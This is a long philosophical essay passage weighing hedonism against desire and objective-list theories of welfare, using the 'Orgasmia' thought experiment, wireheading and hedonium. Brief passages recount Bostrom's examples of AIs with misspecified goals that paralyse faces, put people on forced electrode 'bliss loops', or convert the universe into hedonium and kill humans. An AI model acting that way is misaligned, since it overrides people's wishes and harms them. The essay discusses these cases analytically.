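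Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer develop Sidgwick's view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Singer had long measured welfare by preferences, and the book marks a change in his view. According to Tomasik, he now believes that only consciously experienced events matter, though he doesn't limit valuable experience to raw pleasure and pain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer follow Sidgwick in treating pleasure as a feeling that the person feeling it finds desirable, considered simply as a feeling. The mathematician can agree that her evenings are desirable in that sense, but she thinks that something else is missing, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer have to say that she is wrong.

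Sidgwick's observation about common sense isn't much help here. Achievements usually bring happiness in ordinary life, so our praise for them would follow happiness fairly closely even if we valued both. People with orgasmia are happy whether or not they achieve anything, which leaves only his appeal to calm reflection. Many people who reflect on two equally happy mathematicians still think the one with the proof has the better life. Hedonists can attribute some of this judgment to a bias towards the familiar, though surveys about the experience machine suggest that bias is only part of the explanation.

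Someone who doubts that there are objective facts about value will not expect everyone to reach Sidgwick's answer. She can agree that pleasure is always welcome, other things being equal, but deny that anyone could learn by introspection how much else to give up for it. Parfit mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Another patient might take the drugs, and on an anti-realist view neither has to be mistaken. Tomasik makes a similar point with imaginary aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, which seems to him no more absurd than some human values.

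This answers the charge that the mathematician has misunderstood what matters. It doesn't establish premise 4, because people can reasonably aim at things other than their own welfare. It also means that, if there are no objective facts about value, the objector can use Orgasmia to show the rest of us that we don't share a contented hedonist's standard, but not to prove that he is mistaken about his own life.

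Nelson also argues that hedonism is simpler than its rivals. Hedonists hold that the welfare in a life is only the sum of its pleasures minus the sum of its pains. He treats simplicity as a tiebreaker, so he first has to show that hedonism is otherwise as plausible as the other theories. Whether he can depends partly on how well desire theorists can deal with problem cases of their own.

### Wants that aren't about your own life

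Parfit imagines that you want an ill stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but you never hear about it. He uses this example to reject the view that every satisfied want is good for the person who has it. The view that every frustrated want is bad for that person has the same problem. If the stranger dies and you never hear about it, that is terrible for the stranger, but your life doesn't seem to go any worse. So premise 4 is too broad if it covers every intrinsic preference.

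A hedonist will say that the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit because he never feels any different. Parfit says it doesn't benefit him because his want wasn't about his own life, and he proposes the Success Theory, which counts only wants that are. We can compare the two explanations using a want that is about someone's own life and goes unmet without her knowledge, such as Parfit's example of the want not to be deceived. If your friends deceive you and you never find out, this is bad for you according to the Success Theory but not according to hedonism. People who think that the deceived person is worse off should prefer Parfit's explanation of the stranger's case.

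The Success Theory needs a limit on which wants count as being about one's own life, because almost any want can be reworded to fit. A man who wants his children to do well might say that he wants to be someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that if he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. Similarly, if an avalanche kills an exile's child and the exile never hears of it, the Success Theory implies that the exile's own life goes no worse.

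The mathematician's main want easily meets this condition. She wants the theorem proved, which may not be about her life, but she also wants to prove it herself, which is. The mother's case is harder. Her wish that her daughter be healthy looks like the exile's wish that his child be alive and well. But she has also spent years trying to get the girl treated, and those efforts are a large part of her life. Parfit counts an exile's want to be a successful parent for this kind of reason. The mother may also want to walk her daughter to school, which is about a life they share.

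A Success Theorist would therefore count only some of the frustrated wants in Orgasmia as bad for the people who have them. The illness would still be bad for the daughter, who wants to be well, and probably for the mother, because her efforts have failed. It would not be bad for a cousin who merely wishes the girl well, which answers Ord's worry about counting one person's welfare several times.

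### Wants based on ignorance

People also want things because they have the facts wrong. Tomasik gives the example of a voter who wants lower taxes but would be better off in a society with higher ones. The usual response is to count informed wants, which are what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. Sidgwick considered a demanding version, in which a man's good is what he would want if he had "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination" the consequences of everything he could do.

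The mathematician probably has a complaint even if her theorem is false. There may be a counterexample among numbers too large for anyone to have checked. If she knew that, she would stop wanting to prove the theorem, so a desire theorist who counts only informed wants wouldn't count her failure to prove it. But she would probably want to find the counterexample instead, and in Orgasmia she doesn't do that either. If the theorem is true but the proof is beyond her, she might have chosen an easier problem had she known, and her loss is that she never solved it.

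The mother's case is simpler. If she learned that there was no treatment, she might stop calling doctors, but she would still want her daughter to be well, because that wish never depended on believing she could make it come true.

Orgasmia casts doubt on what a hedonist might hope, that people with full information would want only pleasure, because everyone there knows what constant happiness is like. Sidgwick gave up the informed-want theory because, Parfit explains, he thought even a fully informed desire could be irrational. He held instead that a person's good is what she would want if her desires were in harmony with reason. If it is rational to want only pleasant experience, this standard excludes the mathematician's want for a proof. But we would need to know already that a proof isn't worth wanting, and the objector denies that.

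### Missing something worth having

Objective list theorists explain what is wrong in Orgasmia differently. They say the mathematician has missed an important achievement and the daughter has missed much of her childhood, and that this is bad for them whether or not they mind. Parfit says these theorists disagree with desire theorists about the order of explanation. The Success Theory holds that it is bad for people to be deceived because they don't want to be, while an objective list theory holds that people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

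We can't use the mathematician's case to decide which explanation is right, because a proof is both wanted and worthwhile. John Rawls invented a better test case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), about an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Because he enjoys counting, a hedonist could also say that it is good for him. Parfit adds that the man knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics but prefers to count.

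If the grass counter lived in Orgasmia, he would feel superb all day whether he counted or not, but he would still want to count more than he wanted anything else. Suppose he never finishes, because it snows or his neighbour mows the lawn when he is halfway across it. If he wants to count grass as strongly as the mathematician wants her proof, a desire theorist has to say that failing is just as bad for him as it is for her. An objective list theorist may see almost no loss, since the number of blades in a lawn is hardly worth knowing.

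The table compares him with the mathematician and with the gardener, who wants only to feel good. In this example, the gardener has no friends and understands very little.

| Person in Orgasmia | What is missing | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | A proof she wants | No loss | Serious loss | Serious loss |
| Grass counter | A count he wants | No loss | Serious loss | Little or no loss |
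| Gardener | Friends and knowledge he doesn't want | No loss | No loss | Serious loss |

To decide between these verdicts, we can imagine a second grass counter who is just as happy as the first but finishes every lawn. If he seems to have the better life, that supports premise 4, and the support doesn't depend on admiring mathematics. But we might be picturing the first man as exasperated, when he feels wonderful. We might also be crediting the second man with an achievement, however silly, which an objective list theorist could do too.

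A reader who feels sorry for the mathematician but not for the grass counter is probably responding to the value of the proof. This gives the reader a reason to reject hedonism, but it doesn't support premise 4. She should also think that the friendless gardener is badly off, even though he has everything he wants.

In a nastier example from Parfit, a man most wants to spend his life secretly causing as much pain as he can. In Orgasmia he fails, because nobody there can feel pain. Premise 4 implies that his failure is bad for him in one respect. A desire theorist can accept this and add that his failure is very good for everyone else. We may also be reluctant to call it a misfortune because we think he deserves it. The grass counter is a better test because he does no harm.

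A desire theorist might dismiss such people as unrealistic, because fully informed human beings don't want to spend their lives in these ways. Parfit doesn't think this is an adequate defence, because a theory that is wrong about imaginary people is still wrong. Anyone who uses Orgasmia to object to hedonism can't consistently disagree with him, since Orgasmia is imaginary too.

### Whether to give people happiness or what they want

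Tomasik appeals to the Golden Rule, and thinks it kinder to give people what they want than to aim at their happiness. If someone wanted to help him, he would ask them to do what he cares about most, which is to reduce suffering. If they aimed at his happiness instead, the best they could do would be to erase his concern for suffering and fill him with drugs, which he wouldn't want.

Tomasik later noticed that the argument is slightly circular. The rule is to treat others as we would *have them* treat us, so anyone who starts from it already assumes that preferences are what count. A hedonist could instead adopt the rule of improving other people's feelings as one would improve one's own. Tomasik finds the original rule simpler and more general because it requires no assumption about what people want.

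In one of Tomasik's examples, a friend goes to take a shower and leaves a diary marked "private" on the shelf. Reading it would violate her wishes even if nobody ever found out. Tomasik pictures such wishes as invisible strings that we break by stepping on them. To object to reading the diary, a hedonistic utilitarian would have to point to other consequences, such as the damage prying does to our habits. That answer would not work in Orgasmia, because no amount of prying would make anyone there less happy.

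Tomasik takes the problems with preferences just as seriously. He imagines a pig that wants above all else for somebody to torture it, and keeps wanting this while in agony. He also asks how to count wants that nobody thinks about, such as the want not to hang upside down from an elephant's trunk. A person seems to have infinitely many of these. If they all count, we would learn little about what the mathematician cares about by adding up her satisfied and frustrated wants.

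To deal with the case of the pig, Tomasik compares a decision to an election in which different brain systems vote, and he would give some weight to the losing side as well as the winner. The pig's pain systems vote against the torture, even though their votes are miscounted. On this view, the parts of the mathematician's brain that enjoy her happiness have what they want, but the parts that keep her working on the theorem don't. Orgasmia would be good for her in one way and bad in another, which is all that premise 4 requires.

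The drawback of this approach is that it gives other people a reason to overrule her. An official with a brain scanner could announce that most of her neurons were satisfied and that her complaints didn't represent them. Tomasik worries that the official might understand her less well than she understands herself, and that such power could easily corrupt. He leans towards satisfying the wants people would have if they were wiser and better informed, though he has strong intuitions on both sides.

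### Goods that must be both wanted and enjoyed

Other philosophers combine theories of welfare. Parfit suggests that hedonists and objective list theorists may each have found half of the truth. A person may get little or no good from pleasure in something worthless, or from knowledge or love that she neither wants nor enjoys. On this view, what is good for her is to have something worthwhile that she both wants and enjoys.

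Parfit gives no formula, but a simple one brings out how demanding the idea is. Let $v_i$ be how worthwhile something in a person's life is, $d_i$ how much she wants it and $e_i$ how much she enjoys it, each between 0 and 1. Her welfare is then

$$W = \sum_i v_i\, d_i\, e_i.$$

If a thing's worth, how much the person wants it, or how much they enjoy it is 0, it adds nothing to their life. In an ordinary world, a proof with a worth of 0.9 that the mathematician wants fully and enjoys at 0.8 adds 0.72. A fully counted lawn with a worth of 0.05, which the grass counter wants and enjoys as much as the mathematician does the proof, adds only 0.04.

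The mathematician has no proof in Orgasmia, and whether she has lost anything depends on how good a proof would have been for her there. If she can still enjoy her work in particular, a proof would have been very good for her, and she has missed a great deal. If her happiness is a constant feeling that isn't about anything, she wouldn't have enjoyed the proof at all, so even complete success would have added nothing.

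A hybrid theorist can still object to a world of constant glow. The pleasure there isn't pleasure in anything worthwhile, so on the strict version of the view it does people no good, however intense it is. By this standard the mathematician, the gardener and the grass counter all have poor lives. Premise 4 doesn't support a conclusion this harsh, because it allows that the pleasure could be very good for them.

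A hybrid theorist would find it harder to call anything in Orgasmia *bad* for people. The natural rule would be that a thing is bad for someone if it is worth avoiding, she doesn't want it, and it is unpleasant. Nothing in Orgasmia is unpleasant, so even the daughter's disease would not count as bad. The hybrid theorist could claim only that people there lack good things, which is weaker but still contradicts hedonism.

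Some philosophers doubt that every good has to be enjoyed. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues that there are at least two basic goods, one that can be good for a person only while she feels pleasure and another that can be good for her even when she doesn't. If achievement can be good for people without enjoyment, a mathematician who finishes her proof while depressed has gained something, and a counterpart in Orgasmia who never finishes it has missed something, even if she could never have enjoyed finishing it.

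Bramble objects instead that people can't keep the experience requirement and avoid hedonism just by adopting a hybrid view, on which every benefit has to include some pleasure. Take a view on which pleasure together with fame is good for a person, and suppose that a singer enjoys being famous. If the public forgets her without her finding out, she keeps the pleasure but loses the fame, so on this view she is worse off although her experience hasn't changed. Anyone who accepts the experience requirement has to reject such views along with premise 4. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood combines pleasure and desire differently. He argues that the best version of hedonism is the best version of the desire theory, because pleasure is itself the subjective satisfaction of desire.

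Hedonists have also tried adding a condition of their own. Berkovski examines a rule on which a pleasure counts for less if the thing that pleases the person isn't so. If a pleasure has intensity $I$ and is about a supposed fact $S$, its contribution to welfare is

$$W_P = \begin{cases} I & \text{if } S \text{ is the case} \\ nI & \text{if } S \text{ is not the case,} \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is well below 1. A tennis fan who is thrilled to have shaken Roger Federer's hand, but who actually met a lookalike, gets only a fraction of the benefit. Berkovski objects that the theory is then no longer a form of hedonism, because whether the man was Federer isn't a fact about the fan's mind.

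The rule lets a hedonist object to the experience machine, where people are delighted by things that aren't happening. But it doesn't discount any of the mathematician's pleasure in Orgasmia, because she doesn't believe that she has proved her theorem and isn't pleased about anything false. A hedonist who adopts the rule still has to say that her failure to prove the theorem doesn't make her life worse.

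## What the objection says about hedonistic utopias

Proposals for a much happier future vary widely. A government could put electrodes into the brains of people who refuse them, or a clinic could sell electrodes to people who ask. A civilisation could fill distant galaxies with hedonium, or it could raise everyone's usual mood and leave the rest of life as it is. Premise 4 is about people who don't get what they intrinsically want, so it counts against a proposal only if the proposal would put someone in that position.

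### Happiness by force

In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman imagines how wireheading might spread. It starts as a luxury retirement for people rich enough to pay others to look after their bodies. The price falls, and eventually most people work for fifteen years, save up, and plug in at thirty. A few refuse, and Kaufman asks whether the government should wire them up anyway.

He thinks that if only happiness matters, it hardly matters that the holdouts hate the idea. Suppose one of them would otherwise spend fifty years at a happiness of 6 out of 10. The programme gives her a month of terror at −10, followed by fifty years at 10. If each extra unit of happiness for a year counts as one point, she gains 200 points over the fifty years and loses little more than one during the month of terror. Other people's distress at the programme would have to be enormous to outweigh that.

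Kaufman finds wireheading repellent, even if he accepts that pleasure from a wire is as good as any other. He dislikes the thought of someone forcing him to do things, even things he agrees would make him happier. So he wonders whether he should try to satisfy people's preferences instead of making them happy.

If the wire doesn't change the holdout's wants, she is in much the same position as the mathematician in Orgasmia. She wants to keep the electrodes out of her head, and she may want a career or a family that the programme makes impossible. Premise 4 implies that frustrating these wants is bad for her, but not that the programme is bad for her overall. An official who gives enough weight to happiness could accept every step of the argument and still order the surgery. To rule this out, we need something like a right to decide what happens to one's own brain. A hedonist about welfare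 can believe in such a right, but a hedonistic utilitarian can defend it only as a rule that usually produces more pleasure.

Kaufman still doubts that preferences settle the matter. A small child may insist that she wants a hot coal, but nobody should give it to her. A very early fetus has no preferences about alcohol, but that doesn't make it fine for a pregnant woman to drink heavily. Kaufman also thinks it matters a great deal whether the future contains ten billion happy people or many times more, though none of them exists yet to have a preference about it. He concludes that neither theory fits his intuitions, though happiness comes closer, and that his intuitions may be wrong where it doesn't fit.

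These cases are a problem for anyone who counts only the wants people have now. The objector to Orgasmia needn't do that, since she can say that a burn is bad for the child because it hurts, and that drinking harms someone who will later have both feelings and wants. But given these cases, she can't defend the holdouts just by saying that people should get whatever they ask for.

Kaufman also considers whether pleasure from a wire is a lesser kind of happiness, but sees no real reason to treat it as one. He points out that doing so wouldn't remove the problem anyway, since people may also strongly object to whatever does give them true happiness. An objective list theorist faces the same difficulty, because a government could force friendship or education on people who don't want them.

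Writers on artificial intelligence use a similar example, in which a machine forces happiness on people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that a programmer can't just write "happiness" into an AI's goal, because she has to define it in terms that the programming language already contains. John Danaher, in an article for IEET, retells some of Bostrom's examples of how this might go wrong. An AI with the goal of making us smile might paralyse our faces, and one with the goal of making us happy might put electrodes in our pleasure centres and keep us on a permanent "bliss loop". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the book, says that such a clever machine would know what we meant, but that its goal isn't to do what we meant. If people on the bliss loop still wanted other things, the result would be Orgasmia. Most of us would call this a terrible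 misunderstanding of the instruction, but a hedonist would need a different objection.

### Happiness by choice

If the gardener buys a wire for himself, the objection doesn't apply to him, because he gets everything he wants.

The mathematician might buy one too. Perhaps she is tired and thinks thirty blissful years are worth giving up the theorem for. She still wants the proof, so premise 4 implies that she has lost something. But she knowingly accepted the loss, and someone who respects her preferences has no reason to stop her.

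Buyers can also be wrong about what they want. In a comment on *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an EA Forum essay, a reader describes learning to enter the jhanas, meditative states that include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure is as strong as ever, but the reader gets bored and feels like doing something less pleasant, without expecting any future benefit from it. This is only one person's report, but it is unusually relevant to premise 2, because the reader can have the pleasure freely and still wants to do something else. Some people who think they resemble the gardener might also find, soon after the operation, that they want something else.

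Other people may have a stake in the choice. Suppose a father of two plugs in for life, after hiring a nurse for himself and a nanny for the children. His children want him to be at dinner and to know who their friends are. These wants are about their own lives, so even Parfit's Success Theory counts them. Without wires of their own, the children would also be miserable, and a hedonist could object on that ground. If they were given wires too, that objection would no longer apply, but the children would still be without their father.

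This gives him a reason not to plug in, though not always a decisive one. A woman whose brother enters a silent monastery loses his company too, and we don't usually think she has the right to forbid it. Strangers who merely disapprove of wireheading have a weaker complaint, because their desire concerns somebody else's life.

### Matter that wants nothing

The objection doesn't apply to hedonium, because hedonium wants nothing beyond its own sensations. Bostrom describes how an AI with hedonism as its goal might make it. To save resources, the AI might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception and language. It might look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery. If Heathwood is right that pleasure requires wanting one's sensations, hedonium wants the sensations it already has. Otherwise,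 it may want nothing at all.

Premise 4 can therefore count against hedonium only because of what happens to everyone else. Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI converting the accessible universe into hedonium. In that scenario we would probably all die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Nearly everyone would then lose most of what they wanted from their lives.

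The AI might instead leave us alone and convert only galaxies that nobody will ever visit. A woman who hoped that people would one day build cities there doesn't get what she wanted, but on the Success Theory she is no worse off, because her hope wasn't about her own life. An engineer who spent forty years designing the first ship to go there has a stronger complaint, but there are few such engineers, and the amount of pleasure is enormous. Hedonium in empty galaxies is by far the largest hedonistic project anyone has proposed, and the argument from Orgasmia gives almost no reason to oppose it. Someone who thinks it would waste a galaxy has to argue that bliss without a life around it isn't worth much, which is the issue Plato's mollusc raises.

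Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI converts everything except the Milky Way, which it sets aside for humans, animals and their descendants. About a hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure. If there are $N$ galaxies, each worth $g$ as hedonium, and the preserve is worth $h$ to a hedonist, then

$$V_{\text{all}} = Ng, \qquad V_{\text{preserve}} = (N-1)g + h.$$

The preserve reduces the hedonist's total by $g - h$, which is less than one part in $N$, or about a hundred-billionth. Bostrom says he is inclined to prefer this option. He accepts that if hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, choosing the preserve means not always putting morality first, but he thinks this choice is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

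Häggström doubts this. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so he thinks what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to judging it. Someone who chooses the preserve might be choosing $10^{24}$ thriving beings over $10^{45}$ even happier ones. By hedonistic standards, that would be far worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth. It seems to him that excusing it because the other galaxies are full of bliss is like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Even so, he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and says he doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his.

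Häggström is right about hedonistic utilitarianism, because on that theory a loss matters according to its absolute size rather than as a fraction of the total. The loss in the equations, $g - h$, is the same whether there are ten galaxies or a hundred billion. Fractions make more sense if we think of the preserve as a settlement between people who disagree, because each of them would ask how much of their ideal future they get.

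Hedonists also have their own reason to be cautious. In *This may be a minor nit, but… is this forum collectively anti-orgasmium*, a contributor points out that if we turn everyone into orgasmium, nobody will be left to discover a still more pleasant kind of orgasmium, or a better argument against hedonistic utilitarianism. This is a good argument for waiting and for keeping some scientists, but not for keeping more of them than the research requires.

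### Hedonistic utilitarians in charge

The essay that drew the comment about meditation gives a more general reason to worry. At present, only creatures with lives can feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to make those lives better or create more of them. This makes it easy to confuse maximising pleasure with maximising the number of happy lives. According to the essay, Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* makes this mistake, since it seems to treat total well-being and the number of worthwhile lives as the same goal. With better technology, maximising one would probably no longer maximise the other.

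One of the essay's examples is a man about to propose to his girlfriend. A computer could simulate his state of mind, simulate her saying yes, and run the moment on a loop forever. That is probably cheaper than simulating how they met and fell in love. Company may be expensive too. In the online game World of Warcraft, a hundred players who never meet need only one connection each to the server. If they all gather in one place, and each pair of players also needs a connection, the total is

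$$100 + \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 5{,}050.$$

Simulated people who know one another would also need to keep track of one another, so giving each of them a desert island might be more efficient. The most efficient pleasure might be one butterfly's experience of sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated as often as possible. According to the essay, this would be a terrible use of the universe.

Premise 4 explains only part of that reaction. The man on the loop wants to marry his girlfriend and never will, so he is as frustrated as anyone in Orgasmia. The butterfly presumably wants nothing beyond the next sip, so a designer who wanted to avoid frustration would choose the butterfly. According to the essay, preference utilitarians face the same problem, because a designer could create brief wants, satisfy them, and make sure none of them was a want to go on existing.

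A hedonist might hope that nothing as simple as a butterfly can feel pleasure. Perhaps pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness requires plans, beliefs and a sense of one's own past. The essay answers with an analogy. If somebody thinks that a country's GDP is what fundamentally matters, he can't answer a hypothetical case in which GDP rises while everyone is worse off by insisting that such cases never happen. If he agrees that we shouldn't pursue GDP in that case, then GDP isn't what he fundamentally cares about. In the same way, anyone who would reject a universe of butterflies if it were possible already values something besides pleasure. The argument is good, but it won't persuade a hedonist who would accept that universe, a position the essay describes as conceivable but "pretty absurd".

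Several readers replied that real hedonistic utilitarians are less dangerous than their theory. One, who accepts hedonistic utilitarianism with considerable doubt, promised to think for a long time before turning the universe into any sort of hedonium. This reader sees people who care about the long-term future as partners in a joint mission, and wouldn't betray them even if certain of being right. That commitment is reassuring, but it is hard to see how hedonistic utilitarianism could justify it. A hedonistic utilitarian who was certain, and who could get away with breaking the agreement, would leave an immense amount of pleasure uncreated by keeping it.

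The reader also doubts that the best hedonistic future would look like a loop, and expects larger minds to produce more pleasure for their size. We can make this precise by supposing that a mind with computing power $c$ has pleasure $c^k$. With a total budget $C$, we can make $C/c$ such minds, and their combined pleasure is

$$\frac{C}{c}\, c^k = C\,c^{\,k-1}.$$

If $k$ is greater than 1, a few vast minds are better than many small ones. With $k = 1.1$, for example, making each mind a million times larger gives about four times as much total pleasure. If $k$ is less than 1, it is better to have many small minds, like those of butterflies. Nobody knows what $k$ is, so the reader's vision of connected minds having immensely rich experiences depends on a guess about its value.

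Another reader, who wrote a paper called *Value Receptacles*, suggests asking whether happiness matters in itself or only because it makes life better for individuals who matter. On the second view, people are more than containers for pleasure. The essay's author likes the distinction but thinks it helps hedonists less than objective list theorists, who can easily say that knowledge is good for a human being and worth nothing in a language model. It is harder for hedonists to say that pleasure is good in a human being and worth nothing in a creature that exists only for a moment.

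### Raising everyone's mood

David Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes something much closer to ordinary life. He wants to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures. He mentions lifelong, all-consuming bliss as one possibility but doesn't argue for it, and he describes the wirehead's life as one option among very many. People would instead have "gradients" of well-being, always feeling wonderful but more so when things went well.

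We can describe this with a simple formula. Let $x$ be how well things are going for someone, from −5 to 5, and let her mood be

$$h = b + kx,$$

where $b$ is her baseline and $k$ is how much events affect her. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Baseline $b$ | Effect of events $k$ | She finds a gap in her proof ($x = -5$) | She proves the theorem ($x = 5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life | 0 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
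| Pearce's gradients | 8 | 0.4 | 6 | 10 |
| Orgasmia | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under Pearce's plan, the mathematician's worst day feels better than her best day does now. But it still feels worse than her good days under the plan, so her feelings still depend on whether her work is succeeding. More importantly, nothing stops it from succeeding. She can find her proof and the mother can see her daughter recover, whereas the Orgasmia thought experiment stipulates that they fail. Some people would still fail under Pearce's plan, as some do today, and premise 4 implies that failing is bad for them in both cases.

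Pearce even expects people to achieve more, because he says dopamine-driven euphoria makes them more motivated and gives them a wider range of things to pursue. But if dopamine drives wanting rather than enjoyment, as the studies with dopamine-blocking drugs suggest, extra dopamine might strengthen people's wants without raising their baseline mood. Pearce has somewhat better evidence that a raised mood is possible. Some people are unusually cheerful all their lives without being manic, and in the early 1950s many tuberculosis patients became exceptionally happy after a few weeks on the drug iproniazid, though most hadn't been depressed.

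Katherine Power reports some doubts about the plan in *The End of Suffering*. Bostrom told her that pain has uses, such as making us snatch a hand from a hot stove, and that we would need something else to do that job. Bruce Charlton, a psychiatrist, argued that a perfectly happy society would lose out to one whose citizens sacrificed happiness for wealth and status. Pearce replied that happy people are harder to dominate, and cited rats that stopped giving way to others when given Prozac. Charlton accepted that happy people are often driven, but still expected a slightly less happy and more driven society to win. If he is right, a society on Pearce's gradients might not last, and its people's projects would fail with it.

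The objection applies more directly to people who don't want to feel so well. Power cites a BBC poll in which 72 percent said they wouldn't take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. Hindriks and Douven's happiness pill was more popular, so the wording evidently matters. A widow who wants to grieve for her husband can't do so fully if her mood never falls below 6. Pearce speculates that future societies may consider it cruel to deliberately re-create today's ordinary moods, and outlaw it. For anyone who wanted to keep those moods, such a law would be like Kaufman's government programme.

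A hedonist also has no clear reason to stop at gradients. A mood of 8 on an average day is worse than a mood of 10, and if robots did all the work, people would no longer need bad days to guide them. Power reports that Pearce describes himself as a negative utilitarian, who mainly wants to minimise suffering, and for that purpose 8 is as good as 10. But in his manifesto, Pearce also looks forward to intensifying joy indefinitely. Someone with that goal would have a reason to lower $k$ as soon as it was safe, and then to replace people with hedonium.

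### Pleasure when nothing needs doing

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls this a "post-instrumental" society, because AI could do almost anything better than we could, including improving ourselves. The mother in Orgasmia would quickly get what she wants in such a world, because a machine would cure her daughter. The mathematician would not, because she wanted to prove her theorem herself and a machine would prove it first.

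*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Bostrom treats safe wireheading as the worst that could happen to people in a utopia. He asks readers not to dismiss it just because drugs and pornography are tawdry. A person could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling what Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity, then feel a different mix of joys in the afternoon. If that seemed meaningless, engineers could add the feeling of meaning. People would then feel neither bored nor empty, but some would still think they were cheating.

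Bostrom offers these people several alternatives. Those who object only to wireheading could spend their time appreciating art, with their brains improved to appreciate it better. If they ran out of great art, they could still enjoy a cup of tea, which may be as good on the 162,330th occasion as it was a century earlier. Those who want a chance of failure could play sports or climb Everest on foot, which people don't consider pointless even though a helicopter can already take them to the top.

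Someone who wants to be needed is harder to provide for. Bostrom suggests that a friend could promise to be sad unless she climbs the mountain, and have a machine make him sad if he can't do so himself. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and is at least partly right, because the friend creates a problem only so that she can solve it. Bostrom also suggests honouring the dead. If your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, no robot can do it for you. This is a better answer for an objector to Orgasmia, who can say that your grandmother's want is real, that you didn't invent it, and that it may still matter after her death.

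The reviewer doubts that even games would survive. If scientists could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift next year, a weightlifting contest would hold little suspense. The reviewer prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly, zones where the machines don't help and a climber who falls really dies. But a climber who has fallen into a crevasse may change her mind and beg for rescue. Whether to save her depends on whether we go by her wishes when she set out or her wishes now, and preference theorists already disagree about that.

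People who want only to enjoy themselves have no complaint about this world, but the mathematician has the same one as in Orgasmia, because she is happy and will never do what she most wanted to do. Here, she fails because everyone else's problems have been solved. For her to be useful, somebody would have to leave a theorem unproved, and perhaps an illness uncured. Bostrom's own description of the book adds that human nature would be fully malleable, so she could also have engineers remove her wish to be useful. Removing it at her request would be much easier to defend than removing it without asking her.

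### Sharing the future with hedonists

Hedonists and their critics agree about most of what to do today, since both think curing disease is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the Better Futures series, argues that this agreement probably won't last. Health is useful for almost any goal, but once everyone has it, people will turn to whatever they value for its own sake. A life designed for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. A life designed to satisfy preferences would look quite different, and each might get worse by the other's standards.

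Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could help. Suppose most people want a good human civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about anywhere else, while a minority are utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible and don't mind where it is. If the majority keep the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy they can reach, both get nearly everything they want. This is the same arrangement as Bostrom's preserve, but neither side has to make a sacrifice, because each gives up what it values least.

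The trade is harder if both sides want all the galaxies they can get. They might then look for what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. If hedonists care only about bliss and others care mainly about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each side controls half of $G$ galaxies. A galaxy devoted wholly to one side's ideal is worth 1 to that side and nothing to the other, while a galaxy of blissful sages is worth $a$ to each. If they go their separate ways, each side gets $G/2$. If they cooperate everywhere, each gets $aG$, so cooperation is better for both only if

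$$a > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Hedonium is efficient because it leaves out memory, language and whatever else wisdom requires. If a sage's brain produces a thousandth as much pleasure as hedonium from the same energy, $a$ is at most 0.001 for the hedonists, and they will do better alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that gains from trade are unlikely when both sides keep wanting more, because each side's ideal is probably so specific that no mixture comes close to it. A world as happy as Orgasmia in which people also get what they want would appeal to both sides, but a strict hedonist could always produce the same happiness with less energy.

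Threats could make trade do more harm than good. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. Hedonists would be especially vulnerable, because anyone with a spare galaxy could threaten to fill it with dolorium. If a unit of energy can produce as much pain as pleasure, as Shulman expected, one such galaxy would cancel out the good in a galaxy of hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should try hard to prevent threats of this kind, even if that requires some sacrifice.

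A majority could also ban hedonium everywhere, including in galaxies it had no use for. An objector who thinks it is bad to override people's wishes about the future needs some way to weigh the majority's wishes against those of the hedonists. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on hedonistic and preference utilitarianism notes a tension between counting how many people are on each side and counting how much power they have. A small group of hedonists may get nothing if we count people, but nearly everything if we count power and they own the spacecraft.

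*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced that the EA Forum would return to the Better Futures essays for a week of discussion in April 2026. One post in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must be recognisably human in its values with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. The post raises the possibility of trade between the two groups. Dividing the galaxies between them would work only if each side could tolerate what the other did in its share. Someone who thinks hedonium is an atrocity would object to it however far away it was, while someone who thinks it merely wastes space could accept the bargain.
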